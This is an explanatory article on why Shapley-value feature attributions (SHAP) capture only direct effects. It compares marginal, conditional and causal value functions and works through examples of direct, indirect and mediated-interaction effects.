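# Direct and indirect effects in feature attribution, and why Shapley values do not separate them

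## Feature attribution and the two ways an input can matter

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs, giving each input a number for its share. People use it to find out why a model gave the output it did for a particular loan applicant, patient or measurement. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that most people compute with a software package called SHAP. The literature review for *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 scientific papers that used an explanation method, and 39 of them used SHAP. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also found that SHAP was the most common method, with 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM, a method for image models, with 7.

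An input can affect a prediction directly, because the model uses it, or indirectly, because it changes other inputs that the model uses. The Shapley value gives each input a single number that does not separate the two effects.

### A model that reads only the temperature

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts how many bicycles people in a city will rent on a given day. The data include the season and the temperature. Season affects temperature, which affects how many people want to ride. The trained model happens to use temperature and ignore season, so it would predict the same number of rentals for two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in fall and one in winter.

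Whether season matters to the prediction depends on the test. If an engineer changed the season entry in the data file from "winter" to "summer", left the temperature entry alone and ran the model again, the prediction would not change. But if summer actually came, the temperature would rise and the prediction would rise with it, so season matters a good deal by that test. The two days at 13 degrees also need different explanations if season counts, because 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for fall.

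Both tests are sound. They change different things, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

### Models, baselines and attributions

A trained model is a function f that takes a row of values x = (x1, ..., xn), one for each feature, and returns a number f(x), such as a count of rentals or a risk of default. Shapley attribution methods only need to run f on chosen inputs, so f can be a short formula or a large neural network.

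An attribution φi is a number for how much feature i contributed to f(x). A contribution needs a point of comparison: as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out, it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output until somebody specifies what the input should have been instead. The prediction at that point of comparison is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common choices for the comparison input, among them a row of zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Shapley methods mostly take the average prediction over the data as the baseline, f0 = E[f(X)], where the capital X stands for a randomly drawn case. The attributions then divide up the difference:

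f(x) = f0 + φ1 + φ2 + ... + φn

If the model predicts 4,500 rentals on an average day and 6,000 for tomorrow, the attributions have to account for the extra 1,500.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide what a group of players can earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of the amount they add over all possible joining orders.

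One of Shapley's examples uses gloves. A matched pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. One person owns a left glove and two people own a right glove each, so there are six possible orders of arrival. The left glove's owner completes a pair except when arriving first, which adds the dollar in four of the six orders and earns a share of 2/3. Each right glove's owner adds the dollar only when arriving second, just after the left glove's owner. This happens in one order out of six, so each gets 1/6, and the three shares add up to the dollar.

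*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats features as the players and the prediction as the money. SHAP starts from the average prediction, fixes the features one by one at their actual values, and credits each change in the expected prediction to the feature just fixed. When the model is non-linear or the features depend on one another, a feature's credit varies with the order, so SHAP averages the credit over all orders.

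To write this down, let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are fixed at their actual values. The rule that supplies this number for every set S is the value function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the number of features altogether. The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The weight in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

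φ1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

where ∅ is the empty set, with nothing fixed. The number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so software usually works from a sample of sets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

The appeal of the formula lies in four properties, which no other way of dividing v has together:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
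- Null player: a feature that never changes v when it joins a set gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

All four axioms are conditions on v, not on f. In the bicycle example, f ignores the season, but that alone does not make season a null player. Season gets zero only if fixing it leaves the expected prediction unchanged, and that depends on the definition of the expected prediction when only season is fixed.

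### What the unfixed features do

Most models cannot run on a row with missing values. To compute v for the set that contains only season, we have to fill in the temperature, and the Shapley formula doesn't specify how. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the step from a model f to a game v "non-trivial" and describe two competing rules for it.

The marginal rule draws the unfixed features from their ordinary distribution regardless of the fixed ones, so v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)], where xS holds the fixed values and Xrest the random ones. If the season is fixed at winter, this rule still draws temperatures from the whole year, including July. The conditional rule draws the unfixed features from cases that match the fixed ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. In the same example, it draws temperatures only from winter days.

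Sarpong and Commey regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and note that these two rules agree only when the features are independent of one another. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also emphasize that the value function has a large effect on the results. The uniqueness theorem guarantees one fair division for each v, but it does not determine which v to use.

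### Causal graphs, and seeing versus doing

A further rule needs some vocabulary from the study of causes. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which others. The graph for the bicycle model is

season → temperature → prediction

Temperature is a mediator here, a feature through which another feature affects the prediction. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, originally 2001) describes a direct effect as influence that no other variable in the model mediates. Season has no direct effect on this prediction because all its influence runs through temperature. The formal definitions add a comparison with a reference value, and they come in several versions that diverge when the model is non-linear.

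The graph also lets us distinguish seeing from doing. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, wrote "do(x)" for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines this operation as replacing the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this means deleting the arrows that point into the variable, as *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) explains in detail. Seeing a value leaves the graph unchanged and only narrows attention to the cases in which the variable happened to have that value.

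If a thermometer reads 30 degrees, it is probably summer, but heating the air to 30 degrees in January does not change the season. From season to temperature, observing and intervening give the same result, provided that nothing else drives both variables. Winter days are cold whether one looks them up in the records or waits for winter to arrive.

The causal value function fixes the features in S by intervention: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The other features respond as they would if someone had set those values in the world. The bicycle example is enough to show how the rules differ.

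| Value function | Season fixed at winter: temperatures come from | Temperature fixed at 13 °C: seasons come from |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the whole year | the whole year |
| Conditional | winter days | days at 13 °C |
| Causal | winter days | the whole year |

Only the causal rule treats the two directions differently, and it can do so only because someone has specified that season affects temperature, since the data do not contain that information. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures that relate a pair of features and all produce the same distribution of data.

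### The computer and the world

The phrase "set the season to winter" is ambiguous, and this ambiguity is behind much of the disagreement over Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues make it explicit by giving each feature two variables, one for the true feature of the object and one for the input that somebody plugs into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but they differ if an engineer types a different value into the program.

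Inside the computer, the causal graph has an arrow from every input to the output and no arrows between inputs. Typing "winter" into the season field does not change the temperature field. Janzing and colleagues stress that working with this graph requires little causal knowledge, because the inputs certainly cause the output and any causal relations among the real-world features can stay unknown.

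In the real world, features cause one another. When winter arrives, the temperature drops, the next day's data records a lower temperature, and the model's output changes. Heskes and colleagues therefore do not separate real-world features from the model's inputs. They argue that with this separation, a root cause such as a genetic marker, which acts mainly through other features, would drop out of the explanation.

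The dispute is about which system an explanation should describe, and that depends on what somebody wants to know. A programmer who suspects that the code uses the season field by mistake needs the graph of the computer, while a planner who wants to know why the forecasts climb every spring needs the graph of the world. The two are easy to confuse because the SHAP software and part of the literature call marginal Shapley values "interventional", even though the intervention takes place in the computer. Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some chosen distribution, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state.

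### The two-feature example

A small model with known numbers makes it possible to compare the methods exactly. It has two features:

- X1 is Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and variance 1.
- X2 = 0.8·X1 + U, where U is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36.

The model is f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x2. The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.3, so U = 0.5. The prediction is 1 + 2.6 = 3.6, and the average prediction is 0.

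X1 can be thought of as how summery the time of year is, and X2 as the temperature, each measured from its average. U is then the part of the temperature that season does not account for. Days with x1 = 1 have an average temperature of 0.8, and this day is 0.5 warmer. The bicycle model did not use season, but this f uses both features, so X1 affects the prediction both directly and through X2, while X2 affects it only directly.

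The noise variance of 0.36 gives X2 a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as X1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Among cases where X2 happens to be 1.3, X1 averages 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, but if someone sets X2 to 1.3, X1 still averages 0. In the other direction, observing and setting give the same result, since X2 averages 0.8 whether X1 happens to be 1 or someone sets it to 1. The direction of the arrow is a stipulation. The data would have the same distribution if X2 came first and X1 equalled 0.8·X2 plus noise of variance 0.36.

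Chen and colleagues use a similar device, with three Gaussian features and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. Linear models are convenient because the expected prediction equals the prediction at the expected inputs, so every v(S) takes one line of arithmetic. Two of the four values are already settled. With nothing fixed, v(∅) = 0, and with both features fixed, v({1,2}) = 3.6, whichever value function one picks. That leaves

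φ1 = ½ · v({1}) + ½ · [ 3.6 − v({2}) ]

and φ2 = 3.6 − φ1. Any difference between the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values of this prediction has to come from v({1}) and v({2}), the expected predictions with one feature fixed and the other left to the value function.

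## How direct and indirect effects are defined

The two-feature example is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much X1 affects the prediction and judge the Shapley values against the result. Each effect compares a reference value of the feature, x*, with the value x that the feature changes to. Direct and indirect effects differ in what happens to the mediator when the feature changes.

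The definitions come from medical statistics, where a treatment corresponds to the feature and a patient's outcome to the prediction. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, added a "pure" direct effect, which Pearl adopted in 2001 and renamed "natural". Every definition of a direct effect involves changing the cause while the mediator stays the same, as Richardson and Rotnitzky explain, but the definitions differ in what "the same" means.

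### Four effects of one change

Let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes, in the case at hand, when somebody sets the feature to x. In the two-feature example X1 is the feature, X2 is the mediator and M(x1) = 0.8·x1 + U. The noise U keeps its value when X1 changes, because it stands for everything else about that day. For a model f that reads both the feature and the mediator, a move from x* to x has these effects:

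- Total effect: TE = f(x, M(x)) − f(x*, M(x*))
- Controlled direct effect at level m: CDE(m) = f(x, m) − f(x*, m)
- Natural direct effect: NDE = f(x, M(x*)) − f(x*, M(x*))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = f(x*, M(x)) − f(x*, M(x*))

Suppose the season changes from winter to summer in a model that reads both season and temperature. For the total effect, the temperature rises as it normally would. For the controlled direct effect, the temperature is held at a chosen value, such as 13 degrees, in both seasons. For the natural direct effect, the season changes to summer, but the temperature stays at what it would have been in winter. For the natural indirect effect, the season stays winter, but the temperature rises to what it would have been in summer.

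The formulas give the effects for a single case, and averaging them over U gives the effects for a population. In medicine, the outcome also depends on unmeasured influences. With a trained model, the only difficulty is finding M(x), which requires knowing how the features cause one another.

Natural effects combine two values of the feature in one expression. In f(x, M(x*)), the feature has its new value, x, while the mediator has the value it would take if the feature still had its old value, x*. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because no single experiment could put one person in both conditions.

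Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel in the total, as they did in early COVID-19 data. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compared China with Italy and treated patients' age as a mediator between country and death. In early March 2020, Italy had a lower death rate than China among confirmed cases in every age group but a higher one overall, because its patients were older. The total effect of changing the country from China to Italy was an increase of 2.2 percentage points in the death rate. The natural indirect effect, calculated by applying China's death rates for each age group to Italy's age mix, was an increase of more than 3 points. The natural direct effect, calculated by applying Italy's death rates for each age group to China's age mix, was negative. It turned positive in mid-March, around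 the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse. These figures depend on who got tested and on the assumption that no hidden factor influences both age and death.

### The true effects in the two-feature example

The case to explain has x1 = 1, x2 = 1.3 and U = 0.5. With the average of X1, which is 0, as the reference value, X2 would have been M(0) = 0.5 instead of M(1) = 1.3. The model f = x1 + 2·x2 gives four predictions:

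| | X2 = 0.5, as if X1 were 0 | X2 = 1.3, as if X1 were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 1 | 2.6 |
| X1 = 1 | 2 | 3.6 |

The total effect is the bottom-right cell minus the top-left cell, 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. The natural direct effect is the difference down the left column, 2 − 1 = 1, and the natural indirect effect is the difference across the top row, 2.6 − 1 = 1.6. The controlled direct effect is also 1 at every level m, because the term 2m cancels.

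In a linear model, the coefficients give these numbers directly. The direct effect of a one-unit change in X1 is its coefficient in f, which is 1. The indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along the path, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, traces this rule to the path analysis Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and 1930s, and shows that the general definitions reproduce it.

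This prediction exceeds the baseline by 3.6. X1 accounts for 2.6 of that, and U accounts for the remaining 1 (2 × 0.5). X2 has only a direct effect, which is 2 per unit. Raising X2 from its average of 0 to 1.3 therefore adds 2.6, which equals the total effect of X1 only by coincidence.

### Aspirin, and two ways to hold a mediator still

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ when the model is non-linear. Pearl illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps this patient only if taken with aspirin.

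To find the natural direct effect, we give the patient the drug but keep aspirin at the level the patient would have chosen without the drug, which is none. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect depends on the dose of aspirin we impose. It is zero if we impose no aspirin, but if the patient has to take aspirin both with and without the drug, the patient recovers only with the drug.

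A doctor deciding whether all patients on the drug should take aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at each dose of aspirin. The manufacturer may instead want to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches. Patients would then take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, an amount that varies from person to person. The average natural direct effect predicts how well this new version would work. The reformulation removes only the arrow from the drug to headaches in the causal graph. As Pearl points out, this is not the same as setting headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

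In feature attribution, the controlled direct effect is easier to obtain than the natural direct effect. An engineer can measure it by editing one field of a recorded row and rerunning the model, with m equal to the recorded values of the other fields. To measure the natural direct effect, the engineer would also have to replace those other fields with the values they would have had if the edited field had been at its reference value.

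Richardson and Rotnitzky also interpret "unchanged" by considering only the people whose mediator would have the same value under either treatment. The treatment's effect on these people is called the principal stratum direct effect. It can't be used in the two-feature example, which has no such cases because X2 moves by 0.8 whenever X1 moves by 1.

### Why nothing can be held fixed to isolate an indirect effect

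Holding the mediators fixed isolates the direct effect, because it blocks every route from the feature to the prediction except the direct arrow. There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating it would require blocking only the direct arrow, and no variable lies on that arrow to hold fixed. Fixing the feature itself would block every route, including those through the mediators.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not always give an indirect effect either. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when the feature and the mediator interact, the controlled direct effect varies with the level of the mediator, and the total effect minus any one of these values has no meaningful causal interpretation. Pearl's 2000 book still treated the indirect effect as a concept without operational meaning.

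Pearl's solution a year later was to change the mediator without changing the feature. We withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Any change in the patient's health then comes from the aspirin alone. Similarly, a company can make a competitor believe it has taken a decision while secretly telling its own staff to ignore the decision. The only consequences are then those of the competitor's reaction. A ban on asking job applicants their sex also removes the direct effect of sex on hiring, if employers have no other way to tell.

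### Path-specific effects

With several mediators, "indirect" can cover many routes. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job search and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops might reduce depression by raising people's confidence, by helping them find work, or in some other way. Confidence might also help people find work, so the routes overlap:

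- workshop → depression
- workshop → confidence → depression
- workshop → job → depression
- workshop → confidence → job → depression

A path-specific effect is the effect that travels along a chosen set of such routes. To calculate it, we pass the new value of the treatment along the chosen routes and the reference value along all the others. Suppose we want the effect that runs through finding a job but not through confidence. Let 1 stand for the workshop and 0 for the booklet, and let L be confidence, M employment and Y depression. The effect is the average of

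Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) − Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(0)))

In both terms the person gets the booklet and has the confidence that goes with it. The terms differ only in the input to the equation for employment, which in one of them is set as if the person had attended the workshop. Holding employment or confidence constant could not achieve this, because employment has to respond to the workshop through one arrow but not through another. The natural direct effect is the special case in which the chosen set contains only the direct arrow, and the natural indirect effect is the case in which it contains every other arrow.

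### When the two natural effects add up

In the two-feature example the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 1.6 add up to the total of 2.6. This does not hold in general, but a slightly different identity does. Consider the reverse change, from x back to x*. Its natural indirect effect keeps the feature at x, which is now the reference value, and lets the mediator move from M(x) to M(x*):

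NIE(reverse) = f(x, M(x*)) − f(x, M(x))

Subtracting this from the natural direct effect of the original change gives

NDE − NIE(reverse) = [ f(x, M(x*)) − f(x*, M(x*)) ] − [ f(x, M(x*)) − f(x, M(x)) ]
= f(x, M(x)) − f(x*, M(x*)) = TE

The cross-world term f(x, M(x*)) appears twice and cancels. The same two lines hold for averages.

The two natural effects of the original change therefore add up to the total whenever reversing the change simply reverses the sign of the indirect effect. To see when that happens, we can write out what remains of the total after subtracting both:

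TE − NDE − NIE = f(x, M(x)) − f(x, M(x*)) − f(x*, M(x)) + f(x*, M(x*))

This remainder is the mediated interaction, one of four terms into which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele divides the total effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out this division. The remainder is zero if f is the sum of a function of the feature and a function of the mediator. Linear models have this form, and so does x1² plus any function of x2. If the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, the remainder is usually not zero.

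Pearl gives an example with invented data about a school training program. The program raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%, and the chance of passing an exam depends on both the program and the homework.

| | Less homework | More than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program | 20% pass | 30% pass |
| With the program | 40% pass | 80% pass |

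The overall pass rate rises from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 points. If students got the program but kept their old homework habits, 60% of them would gain 20 points and 40% would gain 50, so the natural direct effect is 32 points. If they changed their habits without the program, an extra 35% of students would each gain 10 points, so the natural indirect effect is 3.5 points. These two effects add up to 35.5 points, and the remaining 10.5 are mediated interaction.

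Without the extra homework, the program's effect would fall by 14 of its 46 points, or about 30%. But the extra homework alone, without the program, would produce only 3.5 points, or about 8% of the program's effect. Pearl describes the 14 points as the part of the effect owed to mediation and the 3.5 points as the part explained by mediation.

Many authors call the 14 the "natural indirect effect". *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) and Steen and Vansteelandt define it with the treatment at its new value, as f(x, M(x)) − f(x, M(x*)), although the textbook also mentions the other version. With this definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, whatever the form of the model, which Steen and Vansteelandt consider a main attraction of the approach. Pearl objects that this indirect effect is redundant, because it is the total minus the direct effect, and that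 it does not describe the same direction of change as the direct effect. The two effects add up to the total because the definition assigns the whole interaction to the indirect effect, so a reader who sees only the two numbers cannot tell how large the interaction was.

### The AND example

In the exam data the interaction accounts for less than a quarter of the total. In the following example it accounts for all of it. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1:

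f(x1, x2) = x1 AND x2

X2 copies X1, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. When X1 moves from 0 to 1, X2 does too, and the output rises from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 1) = 1, so the total effect is 1.

For the natural direct effect, we set X1 to 1 and keep X2 at 0, which gives f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0. For the natural indirect effect, we keep X1 at 0 and set X2 to 1, which gives f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0. Both are zero even though the change raises the output from 0 to 1. The identity still holds, because the natural indirect effect of the reverse change is f(1, 0) − f(1, 1) = −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1.

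The same thing happens with the aspirin patient if aspirin alone does not help. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeat a similar example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither has any effect alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the patient gets better.

The controlled direct effect of X1 depends on the value of X2. With X2 at 0 it is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and with X2 at 1 it is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1. Two engineers who test this model by editing one field can therefore get different results without either making a mistake. One starts from a recorded row with both inputs at 0, changes X1 to 1 and sees no change in the output. The other starts from a row with both inputs at 1, changes X1 to 0 and sees the output fall from 1 to 0.

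The natural effects also have variants that assign the interaction differently. Steen and Vansteelandt use the word "pure" for an effect that leaves the interaction out and "total" for one that includes it. In the AND example, the choice between them determines the entire result:

| Definitions | Direct | Indirect | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct and pure indirect (Pearl's natural effects) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
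| Pure direct and total indirect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total direct and pure indirect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

VanderWeele's four-part division keeps the interaction separate, but it also requires choosing a level for the mediator. If the chosen level is X2 = 0, the mediated interaction is 1 and the other three parts are 0. If it is X2 = 1, the controlled direct effect is 1, the mediated interaction is still 1, and another interaction term is −1, so the sum is still 1.

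When inputs interact, the direct effect of a feature depends on which two values of the feature are compared and on the values at which the other inputs are held, so it is well defined only once those values are specified. In the two-feature example, the direct effect of moving X1 from 0 to 1 is 1 under all of these definitions, so the choice of definition cannot explain a Shapley value for X1 that differs from 1.

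## Marginal Shapley values and what they leave out

The marginal rule from the first section fixes the features in S and draws the others from their ordinary distribution:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

To estimate this expectation, software takes a sample of rows from the data, called the background, and overwrites the columns in S with the values from the case being explained. It then runs the model on every edited row and averages the outputs. For the season in the bicycle example, it writes "winter" into every row of the year's records and leaves each day's temperature unchanged.

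The unfixed features in each draw come from the same row, so they stay correlated with one another and lose only their correlation with the fixed features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also describes a "joint-marginal" variant, which draws each unfixed feature separately and so removes all correlations.

In SHAP software, "interventional" refers only to overwriting the model's inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses education as an example. The marginal rule sets a person's education and averages over the other features without accounting for how education affects them. Heskes and colleagues called their method "causal Shapley values" because "interventional" already had this narrower meaning.

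### How do() becomes a plain average

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and used marginal expectations as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations. Janzing and colleagues argued that this effort was misguided, because SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations in the first place.

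Their argument starts with a hidden variable Z that affects three features, X1, X2 and X3, which together determine an output Y. Among cases where X1 happens to equal x1, the other two features also have unusual values, because Z influences all three. Part of the difference in Y is therefore due to X2 and X3. If someone sets X1 to x1 instead, X2 and X3 keep their ordinary distribution p(x2, x3), and the expected output is

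E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3

This is a marginal average. The formula would be wrong if X1 caused X2, as season causes temperature, because setting X1 would then also change X2.

The separation between true features and inputs, described in the first section, takes care of that case. Setting the season input to "winter" deletes only the arrow from the true season to that input, so the temperature input goes on copying the true temperature. The same reasoning works for any set of inputs:

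E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The do() on the left refers to the inputs, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation holds for every causal graph of the true features.

This argument was influential. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal rule has become dominant, and SHAP's creators later adopted it because of its causal interpretation.

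Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these are weaker support than their argument. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. In one experiment they generated Gaussian data with three or ten features. In another they took four random features from smartphone motion data, predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal values came closer to the benchmark than conditional values. But in a linear model the benchmark equals the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments measure how far conditional values depart from marginal ones and cannot show which of the two is the better explanation.

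### Why only direct effects can appear

The marginal rule has a property that determines what its scores can measure. Take a feature i that is not in S, and let R be the set of all features other than i and those in S. When i joins S, it adds

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)]

The first expectation has feature i at its actual value x_i, and the second has it at a random value X_i. Both draw the features in R from the same distribution, so we can use the same background row for both and subtract inside the average:

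v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) − f(x_S, X_i, X_R) ]

For each background row, the bracket compares two runs of the model that differ only in feature i. The feature moves from its value in the background row to its actual value, and every other input stays where it is. That is a controlled direct effect, with the other inputs held at x_S and X_R. The Shapley formula then averages over the sets S with weights w(S) that add up to one:

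φi = Σ w(S) · E[ controlled direct effect of moving i from X_i to x_i, others held at x_S and X_R ]

Every marginal Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of controlled direct effects. The other features do not respond to the change in i in these comparisons, so indirect effects cannot contribute to the score. Heskes and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting a feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when the feature is fixed and the distribution of the unfixed features stays the same. The indirect part is the change caused by a shift in that distribution. Under the marginal rule, the distribution never shifts, so the indirect part is zero.

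A feature the model ignores always has a marginal Shapley value of zero, because all its controlled direct effects are zero. Its conditional Shapley value can still be nonzero.

In the two-feature example, X2 averages 0 when only X1 is fixed, and X1 averages 0 when only X2 is fixed. The missing values are therefore

v({1}) = 1 + 2 × 0 = 1
v({2}) = 0 + 2 × 1.3 = 2.6

and the scores are

φ1 = ½ × 1 + ½ × (3.6 − 2.6) = 1
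φ2 = 3.6 − 1 = 2.6

These are the exact direct effects of moving each feature from its average to its actual value:

| | Marginal Shapley value | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| X2, from 0 to 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

The SHAP documentation gives the same rule for linear models: a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

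The marginal Shapley value of X2 includes the indirect effect of X1. X1 contributes 0.8 of X2's value of 1.3. At 2 per unit, this accounts for 1.6 of the 2.6 that X2 receives, and the remaining 1 comes from the noise U. In the bicycle data, the marginal score for temperature likewise includes the effect of all the day's warmth, even the part due to the season.

### When the inputs interact

The scores match the direct effects in this example because the model is linear, so a feature's controlled direct effect is the same whatever values the other inputs are held at. When inputs interact, the marginal Shapley value averages over different controlled direct effects and may not equal any of them.

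In the AND example, suppose that the background is the single row (0, 0) and the case to explain is (1, 1). Fixing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each input scores

½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The controlled direct effect of X1 is 0 when X2 is 0 and 1 when X2 is 1. The score of ½ is the average of the two, because X1 joins before X2 in one order and after it in the other. The natural direct effect of X1 is 0 and its total effect is 1, so the score differs from each by ½. The score also depends on the background. If the background is the actual data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common, the baseline rises to ½ and each input's score falls to ¼.

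The same averaging can assign responsibility to a feature that played no part in a decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men who apply for loans and rejects all other applicants outright. The bank rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit, without checking her credit score, yet SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

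This bank's rule is also an AND, since it lends only to men with good credit. If it approves a share p of all applicants, the baseline is p, and fixing either of Alice's features lowers the expected prediction to 0. Each feature therefore gets a value of −p/2. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the even split to SHAP's reliance on correlation, but the marginal values would be equal even if gender and credit were independent. Being a woman changes the decision only for applicants with good credit, and bad credit changes it only for men. The marginal rule averages over both situations, regardless of which feature the bank checks first.

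With more features, the marginal rule averages over more combinations of values for the other inputs. In each combination, some of these inputs take their values from the case being explained and the rest from background rows. The rule does not single out the mediator values that define a natural direct effect, because finding them requires causal knowledge that the rule does not use.

Averaging controlled direct effects doesn't require the Shapley formula either. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study a simpler score for features that are either 0 or 1. They switch the feature from 0 to 1 in every row, leave the other inputs at their recorded values and average the change in the prediction. This measures an average controlled direct effect without summing over sets of features.

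### What a score near zero means

A marginal Shapley value near zero means that changing the feature from its background values to its actual value, with the other inputs held fixed, makes little difference to the prediction on average. It does not mean that the feature is unimportant. In the bicycle example, season has a value of zero on every day of the year, although the arrival of summer raises the predictions.

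*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking. A gene makes people more likely to smoke, but its marginal Shapley value is zero because the model does not use it. Basu separates two questions about such a model. "Why did my model predict a person has lung cancer?" is about the features the model uses, and marginal values can answer it. "What caused my model to predict" lung cancer is also about whatever led the person to smoke, which can include the gene. Similarly, in a discrimination audit, a protected attribute that scores zero may still affect the prediction through the features the model uses.

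*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an "indirect influence" debate over whether a feature that the model ignores should count as an input. One could rewrite the model without the feature and get the same predictions, which suggests that the feature deserves no credit. But the feature may be a statistical proxy for one that the model does use. The marginal rule gives such a feature a value of zero, which reflects a choice of definition as well as the fact that the model ignores it.

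A feature can also score zero when the model depends heavily on it, if its value is average. Janzing and colleagues discuss the model f = X1 + X2, where each feature is either 1 or 2 and the case to explain has both at 2. If X1 equals 2 in 90% of cases and X2 in 50%, X1 scores 0.1 and X2 scores 0.5. Some critics saw this as unfair, because the model gives the two features equal weight. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its mean does contribute more to the prediction's distance from the average. Positive and negative controlled direct effects can also cancel, so a single score near zero does not show that the model does not use the feature.

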